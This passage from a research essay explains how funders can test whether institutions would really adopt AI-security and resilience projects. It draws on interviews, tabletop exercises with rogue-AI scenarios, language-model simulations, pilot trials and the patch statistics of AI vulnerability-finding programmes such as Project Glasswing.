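Other weaknesses in how officials judge programmes affect such answers. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers changed their views more after good news about a programme than after bad news. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024) asked US government policymakers to value programmes of different sizes and effects. Their valuations rose with impact, but much less than proportionally, though showing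 two programmes side by side made valuations more sensitive to impact. Neither study tested whether officials keep their promises, but together they suggest that a proposer who presents one project by itself, with its best results first, will hear a more favourable answer than the project deserves.

O'Halloran and colleagues suggest improving the rating scales, for example by labelling the top score "strong endorsement with no reservations" or adding questions about what respondents intend to do. These changes might spread the scores out, but respondents would still be predicting the future and would face no consequences for being wrong.

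### Interview questions about facts

An interviewer can reduce the problem by asking about things that have already happened or that the interviewee can look up. Fehlberg and colleagues' interviews illustrate the difference. One question asked clinicians how feasible they or their department "would" find the new service, which invites an opinion. Another asked how it would fit into their current day-to-day practice, which is more likely to prompt a description of the working day. For a security tool offered to a water utility, the questions might be:

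- What was the last security tool you bought, who first asked for it, and how long did the purchase take?
- Which tools have you tried and then stopped using?
- Which line of the current budget would pay for this one, and how much is left in it?
- Who would have to sign, and what has that person turned down recently?
- Who would read the alerts every morning, and what would they stop doing to make time?

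Past purchases give the funder a realistic timetable. If the utility took 14 months to buy its last tool, a one-year grant will run out before the utility has signed anything. Abandoned tools are even more informative, because they show what happens after the initial enthusiasm. If an interviewee remembers that a previous system produced 300 alerts a day and that somebody switched it off in the second month, the new one may well be switched off too.

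The budget question distinguishes people who want the tool from people who can pay for it. "We'd find the money" is a weak answer, while "it would come out of the maintenance contract, which we renew in April" is a strong one. The question about signatures often reveals that someone else would have to approve the project, and the interviewer can then ask for an introduction. Agreeing to make one is further evidence of support, since recommending a project to one's boss takes more conviction than rating it 5 on a form.

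Asking what staff would drop to make time for the tool is probably the most demanding test of feasibility. On a rating scale, people can call a new task feasible without giving up an old one, but their working day doesn't have time for both. If the interviewee can't name anything to drop, the funder should assume that staff will often do other work instead of using the tool.

Suppose a funder interviews security leads at ten utilities. Eight say the tool is doable, four can name a budget line, two can name someone to read the alerts, and only one can name both. From the first answer alone, the funder might expect eight adopters. With the later answers, it can approach one utility now and see what the others lack. A utility with money but no staff might join if a shared service read the alerts. Learning this would help the funder improve the project more than another round of ratings would.

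The interviews should not be limited to people who replied eagerly to the first email. Finance officers and operators see different obstacles from security leads, and someone who has already refused a similar product can explain why. Five or six conversations across these roles may be more useful than 50 questionnaires from people in one role, though they are too few to estimate what percentage of the whole sector would adopt the project.

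Interviewees can still mislead. Someone who hopes for a subsidy has a reason to claim there is no money in the budget, and someone who wants to please may say last year's purchases went more smoothly than they did. The funder can check some answers against the budgets, board minutes and contract awards that public bodies often publish. The case for asking these questions is mostly common sense, so the answers belong in the funder's adoption records, next to the experts' forecasts.

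Questions about the past are also biased against new kinds of project, because no utility will have bought a tool that didn't exist last year, and no hospital budgeted for AI-assisted attacks before they began. For these projects, the interviewer can ask about the last time the organisation took on an unfamiliar duty, such as complying with a new reporting rule or handling an emergency during a drought. Useful details include who noticed the need, where the money came from, and whether anyone still does the work. An organisation that has created a new routine before may do so again, even if its current budget doesn't include the project.

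## Testing a proposal in a tabletop exercise or simulation

Interviews about past decisions have limited use when a project is meant for a crisis nobody has been through. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to use the project hear about an imagined crisis in stages and say what they would do. The session takes a few hours of their time and little money. Most tabletop exercises are meant to train people or gather ideas, so a funder who wants to test a proposal has to change the design.

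### How an exercise runs

RAND's exercises on advanced AI use a format called "The Day After". RAND had earlier used this format to study nuclear proliferation, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Each session lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 players need no preparation. They act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in a security crisis, while a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.

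In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. They respond to this and then reconsider their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from different sessions.

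Releasing the information in stages makes players commit to decisions while they are still uncertain. The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they needed China's help with containment if a rogue AI was behind it, and they could hardly do both. A proposal that assumes everyone knows the cause could be useless in that first week, even if it looks excellent on paper.

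To test a particular project, a funder would need the adopter's own staff and a smaller crisis. Suppose the project is a service that watches water utilities' control systems and recommends disconnecting a plant when an attacker seems to be inside. A session might go like this:

1. The utility's head of operations, security lead, lawyer and finance officer play themselves. Someone from the regulator and someone from the control-system vendor join them.
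2. At 6 a.m. on an imagined Saturday, the service reports that somebody is probably changing the pump settings, and recommends disconnecting the plant. The players have ten minutes to decide.
3. The vendor calls it a false alarm, and a hospital rings to ask whether its water is safe. The players have ten more minutes.
4. A second utility reports the same changes. The players decide again, and have to live with what they did earlier.
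5. A notetaker writes down each decision, when it came, who made it and whose approval the players thought they needed.
6. In the debrief, the players explain what held them up and who would have to change which procedure before they could use the service for real.

### Turning it into a test

In an ordinary exercise, almost any result can seem to support the project. If the players use the service, it looks valuable, and if they ignore it, they seem to need more training. The funder should therefore write down before the first session which results would count against the proposal. For the water service, these might be:

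- In at least half of the sessions, nobody can say who may order the disconnection.
- Groups that receive the service's warning take as long to protect the plant as groups that don't.
- The players refuse to act on the warning until the vendor confirms it.

The first result would mean that the utilities need to settle who has the authority before anyone pays for more software. The third would suggest that the vendor should run the service.

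The second requires a comparison, so the funder can randomly choose which sessions get the service's warning and which get only the utility's usual alarms, keeping everything else the same. The same group shouldn't play both versions, because the second time it would already know how the scenario ends.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame about a clash between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They randomly assigned the teams to different versions of the scenario. A new AI-enabled weapon was either highly accurate or less so, its crew's training varied, and China later wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. China's stance changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. In an interview, many of the experts might well have said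 that accuracy would influence them.

The statistical sample size is the 48 teams, not the 214 people, because members of a team influence each other. Suppose a funder runs eight sessions on the water service, four with it and four without, and three groups with the service disconnect the plant in time but only one without it does. If the service made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to succeed anyway, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 24% of the time. With ten sessions of each kind, the probability of a result at least as favourable as eight against three would be about 3%. Few funders will pay for 20 sessions, so funders should mostly look for obstacles that come up every time, such as a missing signature.

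Smith and colleagues planned later runs of their scenario in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly, a capability earlier players had asked for. Comparing these runs with the earlier ones would be close to a test with and without a proposal, but it would be risky because RAND made small changes to the scenario between sessions and the players differed. Only one of the 12 players in the third session was a current or former official, compared with all 11 in the fourth. Randomly assigning new sessions to have the tracing capability or not would avoid both problems.

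Even a well-run comparison of this kind skips the hardest step in adoption, because the players are given a tool that has already been bought, installed and maintained. A funder could add an earlier turn, set a year before the crisis, in which the players have a fixed budget and must choose between the tool, a new pump and two more engineers. The money would still be imaginary, but the players would have to give up the other options to get the tool.

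### What exercises on AI have found

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Published results cover far fewer. They include Smith and colleagues' report and three others. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic that starts when an AI-designed virus escapes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions that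 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed for European governments.

| Scenario | Sessions | Players | What they wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | Fast analysis of AI attacks, sturdier infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Typically 10–16 per session | Ability to check claims about AI progress; a framework for working with AI companies |
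| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT (Germany, the Netherlands, France) | 3 | 15–20 senior officials per session | Agreed crisis thresholds, independent testing of AI models, among others |

These exercises are useful for finding gaps in authority, though none set out to test whether an institution would adopt a particular project. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to shut down infected machines without switching off everything else. They judged the US government poor at this and saw that it would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. So a funder considering an emergency shutdown switch should talk to those companies as well as the government.

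The exercises also reveal tasks that nobody is clearly responsible for. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a team that could quickly analyse a rogue AI model, but were unsure whether it should be part of the government or depend on AI companies, which employ most of the experts. In the European scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government has funded and publicly backed. The officials could judge the model's risks only from what the developer chose to tell them. They noted that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to demand more information.

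Exercises also make slow communication easy to spot. The European officials spent part of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. In Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive responses that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is a warning sign for funders, because a project that works only when officials skip their own procedures is unlikely to be adopted outside a crisis.

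Some exercises leave a less specific record. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios. In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, players represent governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu racing to build transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators ran games from September 2020 to July 2024, and an independent party then questioned them about what they had learned. The lessons are the facilitators' own judgements, so they are better for suggesting how a race might develop than for estimating how often officials would accept a given safeguard.

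### What players don't have to pay for

The biggest omission from these exercises is budgets. The Robot Insurgency players asked for seven main capabilities and five plans, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, but did not have to pay for any of this or say which existing programme to cut. The Viral Uplift players did at least rank early warning above their other needs, but a health ministry would also have to rank it against hospital beds.

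Routine maintenance hardly appears in a crisis exercise that lasts two turns. Players may rely on a warning service without asking who paid for the subscription or who was still updating the contact list after eleven months. An exercise can also make a project seem more urgent than it will on a normal working day, because its designers wrote a scenario that requires the project.

Participants in an exercise discuss political consequences but don't have to face them. The European officials recognised that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting a failure of government and turning on a company that the state had promoted. Those consequences are easier to accept in an exercise than in office, where a minister would have to defend the decision in parliament and might see the company move abroad.

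The players may also be unusually receptive to a proposal. RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy or who had shown an interest in it. That makes sense for gathering ideas, but the finance officer who decides whether an institution adopts a project may have no interest in AI. Of the 50 Robot Insurgency players, 33 were analysts, and an analyst who plays the Treasury secretary can only guess what the department would refuse.

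The facilitator and notetakers can also influence the result. The facilitator draws out responses and presents prepared options, so a favourite project may get more attention just because it is on the list. RAND's notetakers record what players request and the capabilities the discussion seems to imply, so some findings depend on the analysts' interpretation. In a test, players should write down their own decisions before the discussion starts, and someone who doesn't know which groups had the project should then judge the notes.

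There is little evidence on whether the decisions players make in AI exercises match the ones they make later. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the published findings concern what players said during the exercises. Funders could learn more without waiting for a catastrophe by calling the players' agencies a year later and asking which of the requested capabilities had received money, staff or a formal owner. If officials regularly ask for things in exercises that their agencies never buy, funders should give such requests less weight in future.

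### Language models as players

Language models can play the same exercise thousands of times for very little money, which would solve the problem of small samples if they behaved like officials. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in their wargame, with 80 games for each set-up, and compared how often the models and the human teams chose each of 21 possible actions. The difference was not statistically significant for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, but with only 48 human teams, moderate differences could easily go unnoticed.

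The models did worse at representing different kinds of people. Describing players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices, and the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". This is a serious flaw for testing adoption, which, under Allison's bargaining model, may depend on whether one finance officer objects. All three models are now badly out of date, and current ones may simulate arguments more convincingly, but the two newer models in the test matched people on fewer actions than the oldest did.

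Running a simulation more times can make its results more precise, but it won't correct errors that always point the same way. For example, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, a 2024 paper on wargames, cites earlier findings that computer-assisted games made play more rational but also led to more use of nuclear weapons, and that language models tended to escalate crises.

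*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) checked simulations against records of real AI policies. It gave language models information about each policy and asked which groups would gain or lose from it. A single prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than separate agents that each played one group. Letting the agents revise their answers after reading each other's barely helped. Staging a lifelike debate between simulated stakeholders may therefore work less well than asking one model to consider them all. The study used another language model to help extract the correct answers from expert analyses, so the scores depend on how accurately that model read them.

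They also tried to predict which of 99 bills would pass. A model given only a bill's text scored 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. A base rate again did better, scoring 0.86 using only whether the bill was before the US Congress. Giving the model a record of earlier events along with the text raised its score to 0.89.

In another experiment, they replayed 121 decisions in which simulated agents had accepted a partner's proposal, this time under different conditions. Agents chose the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% when the action was simply listed as an option. A simulation that introduces a project and counts how many agents adopt it could therefore be measuring little more than the effect of listing it as an option. To account for this, the comparison session without the project should offer a rival option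 in equal detail. Human players may be prone to the same effect, and RAND's practice of offering prepared options makes it hard to rule out.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing a simulation's rules, such as who speaks when and who sees what, could alter the outcome even when the agents and their preferences stayed the same. A funder should at least run a simulated meeting once with the finance officer speaking first and once with the officer speaking last. If the project passes in only one of those runs, the result is weak evidence of what would happen in the real meeting.

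*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that models can reproduce a human group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its members behave. Such a model may be a poor guide to what an intervention would change, which is what a funder testing a project needs to know. The paper concludes that simulations can't currently replace experiments with human participants. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or without being accountable for the result. Participation is easy to arrange for a water utility, since its lawyer can read what the simulated lawyer said and correct it.

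Models are probably most useful for preparing a session with people. They can look for flaws in the script and suggest objections, so that the scenario can be fixed before six managers spend an afternoon on it. Le and colleagues found that 16 examples of earlier policies with known effects improved predictions in eight of nine set-ups, while richer descriptions of the actors lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. The funder should therefore give the model a file of the utility's past decisions before adding detailed descriptions of the actors.

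### A fire drill for the people in charge

Exercises are especially hard to design for decisions at the top of an AI company. The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society from within Anthropic, still listed this as an open question in its May 2026 research agenda. Anthropic (2026) asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating pace, and what tabletop exercise would actually test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments.

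Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI executives were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published results, so outsiders can't tell whether these discussions have changed any decision.

The main difficulty is that a chief executive loses nothing by pausing an imaginary model, while a real pause might cost billions of dollars and let a rival get ahead. Parts of the process are easier to test. An unannounced drill could show whether board members can meet within an hour, whether anyone except the chief executive briefs them, and whether the government official who gets the call knows what to do next. The organisers could write down beforehand what the company's safety rules require in the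 scenario, then record every departure from them. They could also compare the leaders' decisions in the exercise with what the same people do when a real model fails a safety test.

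## Trying a proposal inside an institution

In a pilot, unlike a tabletop exercise, a working institution has to fit the tool into a normal week, and the funder can see whether anyone uses it. But people use the word "pilot" for at least three different tests, and a funder can easily mistake a good result in one for evidence that the tool would pass another.

### Three tests and when to stop them

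A feasibility study asks whether this organisation can run the project. An efficacy trial asks whether the project works in good conditions, usually with its designers on hand. A test at scale asks whether it still works with ordinary staff and budgets. For an AI tool that warns water utilities about intruders, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Set-up | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | One utility and its own staff, for six weeks | Nobody has permission to connect the tool by week three, or staff leave most alerts unread for more than a day |
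| Efficacy trial | Planted attacks, with the vendor's engineers on site | The tool catches no more attacks than the existing alarms, or even the most favourable reading of the data shows too small a gain to justify the price |
| Test at scale | Twenty utilities, some of them reluctant, with no outside help | Three months after the support ends, fewer than half of the utilities still act on the alerts |

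These thresholds are invented, and a funder should set its own before the test begins. Otherwise, the people running a disappointing pilot will nearly always ask for more time.

A project can sometimes continue after a trial is stopped. If one utility can't run the tool, another might be able to. If the tool fails even with its own engineers there to help, no adopter will be able to make it work. If it fails at scale, the project usually needs a cheaper or simpler version.

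A six-week feasibility study at one utility can't show that the tool prevents harm, because the utility may not be attacked in that time. But the study is cheap enough that a seed grant like those from the UK's AI Security Institute would probably cover it.

### Why good results shrink

Published trials tend to overstate what an ordinary institution will get. The best measurement of this comes from nudges like those US cities tested. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including all those run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. One of these units, the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office, ran the city trials. The average nudge raised the share of people who responded as intended by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

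DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, academics used personal contact more often, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. An earlier working paper of the same name (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap.

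The sample sizes in the working paper help explain the bias. The median nudge in a journal went to 484 people, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. By the standard formula, such a trial reaches statistical significance only if it measures an effect of at least 4.4 points. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, this happens by luck about 9% of the time. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish only about a tenth of trials without a significant result. If they publish every significant result, about half of the published trials of that nudge will report at least three times its true effect. The units' median nudge went to 10,006 people, and they kept records of every trial, so chance distorted their results much less.

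The units' staff also reported stricter institutional constraints than the academics did, and said the nudges they tested were further from their ideal design. AI projects are likely to face similar constraints. A utility's lawyers may remove a feature, and its network team may restrict the tool to office computers, so the funder needs to test the version that remains after these changes.

Hundreds of organisations adopted behavioural methods, partly because early trials were promising (*Scaling Nudges*, 2025). When DellaVigna and Linos later asked people to predict the units' results, the median forecast was 4 points, but people who worked on nudges professionally predicted 1.95. A funder who wants to estimate an effect's size should therefore ask someone who has run similar trials inside institutions.

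The sixfold difference is specific to nudges and shouldn't be used to discount the benefits of a security tool. But selective reporting could easily be worse for AI projects, because much of the early evidence on a tool comes from the company that makes it.

### Who volunteers first

Even a large, honestly run trial can mislead if it takes place at an unusual institution. The first institutions to volunteer tend to have interested managers, spare staff and a lot to gain. Economists call the resulting error site selection bias.

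Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this bias using 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme covering 8.6 million households. The company Opower ran the programme, which sends households reports on their electricity use. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. The companies also started with households that used a lot of electricity. The predictions were too high even though they were based on ten randomised trials, which is far more evidence than most resilience projects will ever have.

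In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) found a similar problem in government. They used 19,812 official documents to build a database of 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were more economically developed than average, according to the working-paper version. During the trials, local politicians also put in extra effort that nobody could repeat in a national roll-out, and the central government did not fully allow for this when it interpreted the results. A grantee who hopes for a second grant has much the same motive as a local politician trying to impress the ministry.

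Willing sites are suitable for a feasibility study or an efficacy trial, since a project that fails there will probably fail everywhere. But they can mislead a funder who uses them to forecast adoption across a sector. Suppose that one utility in five is enthusiastic about a tool, and that 90% of the enthusiastic utilities would keep it but only 30% of the others would. A funder who piloted the tool only at enthusiastic utilities would forecast that 90% of the sector would keep it, when the true figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

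### What happened after the AI Cyber Challenge

Software security is a good place to look for these problems in AI projects, because outsiders can sometimes count how many flaws reach each step. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the maintainers, who look after the software. The maintainers release a fix, called a patch, and users then have to install it.

The Pentagon's DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, according to *SoK* (2026), a research review of the contest. The final was in effect an efficacy trial. The organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code, and the finalists' systems together found 77% of them, as Daily Security Review's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported. The competition also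 uncovered 27 confirmed flaws that the organisers had not planted, in widely used programs such as curl, according to daily.dev's summary of an account by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* observed that the hard part, using the systems in the real world, was still to come. DARPA had partly prepared for this by requiring finalists to agree to release their systems as open source before they could accept prizes, so that the technology would be available faster (DARPA, 2024). This removes the licence fee, but a volunteer maintainer still has to set up a complicated system, pay for the computing and check what it finds. The winners, Team Atlanta, have since started OSS-CRS, a project to standardise such systems for everyday use, according to Georgia Tech's *From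 Competition to Community*.

FuzzingBrain, another system from the contest, has the clearest results. Its developers ran it on 26 open-source projects and found 62 flaws. Maintainers confirmed 43 of these and had already patched 36, according to OpenSSF. So 58% of the flaws found, and 84% of those confirmed, led to a patch.

The maintainers here adopted the patches, but not necessarily the tool. There seems to be no public count of projects that regularly run any of the contest's systems themselves. OpenSSF now hosts FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS and has set up a group to encourage their use, which at least gives them an owner after the contest. But until maintainers run them, further patches depend on the systems' developers staying interested.

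### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. About 150 more organisations joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks.

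Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software, and outsiders can measure only this part of the programme. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without appearing in the public figures. The table compares the open-source part with FuzzingBrain and with Patch the Planet, an initiative of the security firm Trail of Bits that uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

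| Stage | FuzzingBrain | Patch the Planet | Glasswing, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 62 | No separate figure | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | No separate figure | 2,036 | 5,087 |
| Confirmed or acknowledged | 43 confirmed | 1,357 confirmed | 3,635 acknowledged |
| Patched | 36 | 466 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Glasswing's largest drop comes before any maintainer is involved. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Another 3,225 possible flaws went to maintainers without it, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

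After that, the maintainers' time becomes the limit. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The share patched has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog has grown. Since May, reported flaws have risen by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

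Some of those reports will never need a patch because they are mistaken or describe something harmless, so ignoring them isn't a failure to adopt. "Acknowledged" only means that the maintainer replied. Many reports are also recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. So 12% understates the share of useful reports that will eventually lead to a patch, though nobody can tell by how much.

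The counts are disputed as well. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every patch that maintainers are known to have released. The larger figure is the better measure of adoption, since a released patch works even if the ledger doesn't list it as fixed. VulnCheck also compares fixes with all 37,966 findings, although maintainers had seen only about an eighth of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and Anthropic has an interest in Glasswing looking successful.

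VulnCheck has better evidence on duplicates. The ledger lists 1,654, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that many went to maintainers before Anthropic noticed that they repeated its other reports. A volunteer could have spent an afternoon on each one.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint by publishing a code computed from each flaw's details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered those details. Funders could ask grantees for something similar, such as a sealed forecast of the pilot's results.

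Companies patch their own code much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, and the figure comes from the vendor. But Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The companies were fixing their own software, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. The companies also had the authority and staff to act on what the model found.

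Trail of Bits got patches for 23% of its reports, about twice Glasswing's share. It worked with only 70 codebases, so it could give each more attention and may have chosen more responsive ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one case in which the maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

### When the reports go straight to the maintainers

In October, Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends its findings to volunteer projects without human review. Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers now get reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

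Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scans and rejected only one as invalid. Eleven more were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. The curl project rejected a much larger share of the reports it received from Anthropic. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 by early November, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck reported that, of the 34 published reports, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed nine.

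The testers looked at findings from 48 projects that the scanner rated high or critical, and checked whether they met Anthropic's criteria. Stenberg, however, had to decide whether each report described a real danger to people who use curl. A funder who had read only the testers' results would have badly underestimated his workload. Cornelißen notes that since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many reports were arriving from all sources. An overwhelmed adopter can change its rules in ways that affect every later proposal.

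Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares overloaded maintainers extra work, but it also makes the participating projects a selected group. Even excellent results from them would be weak evidence about overloaded projects, whose flaws may stay open longest.

None of the programmes in the table counts how many operators install a fix, which is the final step. In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, released fixes for two critical flaws. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) points out that systems still running the old version remain vulnerable. Hosting companies and other operators have to install the fixes, and the maintainers can't make them. A funder could estimate the installation rate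 by choosing 20 patches and asking a sample of operators which version they were running 30 and 90 days after each release. This would take one person perhaps a few weeks of work.

### Designing the pilot around the adopter

Where possible, a pilot should use an existing routine. US cities kept 67% of tested changes to existing messages but only 12% of new messages. The security cases are consistent with this. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox through its existing release process. The routine must also have spare capacity. Open-source maintainers had long experience with bug reports, yet several asked Anthropic to slow down. The funder should ask how many more alerts or reports the staff can handle each week, and limit the pilot to that number. Using a routine usually saves time, although the project may have to wait two or three months for the next maintenance window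 or contract renewal.

The adopter should name the person who will run the project after the pilot, and that person should run it during the pilot too. If the vendor's engineers do the daily work until the last week, the funder won't learn whether the adopter's own staff can run the project. The adopter should also name a deputy in case the first person leaves, since DellaVigna and colleagues found somewhat higher adoption where staff from the original trial were still in the department. Getting both names, with their manager's agreement, should take a week or two. If the adopter has to hire someone, it may take six months, and it is better to find that out before the pilot.

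The budget should cover the year after the trial. On a grant of $600,000, a funder might hold back $200,000 for the adopter's running costs in that period. A year may be too little. In PHP, follow-up work from a security audit in 2024 gave early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws, and the fix came out in October 2026. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit, and OpenSSF says funded engineers made the intensive repair work possible. In August, four months after Glasswing began, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Public bodies often set budgets once a year, so the adopter should request its own money when the pilot starts. If it waits for the results, it can lose up to a year.

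At least one site should be unenthusiastic. A funder can pick a few organisations at random from those that ignored or declined the first invitation, and offer to pay for their staff time. The payment makes them a little less typical, but they will still find problems that volunteers overlook or forgive. If 40 of 50 utilities turn down a free pilot, the funder has already learned a lot about the sector from the refusals. Recruiting a reluctant site could easily take two or three months, so it should begin while the willing sites are starting work.

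Running the three tests one after another, with careful recruitment, could take well over a year, and AI models can change a lot in that time. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had a successor by August, four months after Glasswing began. A year-long trial that kept to one version would therefore be evaluating an obsolete tool by the time it ended.

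The funder can avoid much of this by letting the vendor upgrade the model during the pilot. A new version needs another efficacy trial, but a trial with planted attacks may take only a few days. Measurements of who reads the alerts, who can approve a shutdown and how long patches wait for installation remain useful, because they depend much less on the model. If an upgrade sharply changes the number of alerts, however, the funder should repeat the feasibility study, because the workload will have changed.

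Sometimes waiting for a pilot is worse than starting without one. Anthropic had reason to hurry with Glasswing because it expected other companies to build similar models soon. But asking ten maintainers how many reports they could handle each week would have taken only a few days. The answers might have persuaded Anthropic to pay for more reviewing and patching before it sent out thousands of reports.

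## Securing conditional commitments to adopt

An institution can run a successful pilot and still refuse to pay for the project when the trial ends. A funder can find out earlier whether the institution is likely to pay by asking for a conditional commitment, a promise to adopt the project if it meets stated conditions. AI developers have made similar promises about their own models since 2023, and their record shows how easily such promises can fail when they become expensive to keep.

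### Why a costly promise is better evidence

People risk nothing by rating a proposal highly in a survey, which is the source of hypothetical bias. A promise is better evidence if breaking it has consequences, because an institution that doesn't expect to use the project then has a reason not to sign.

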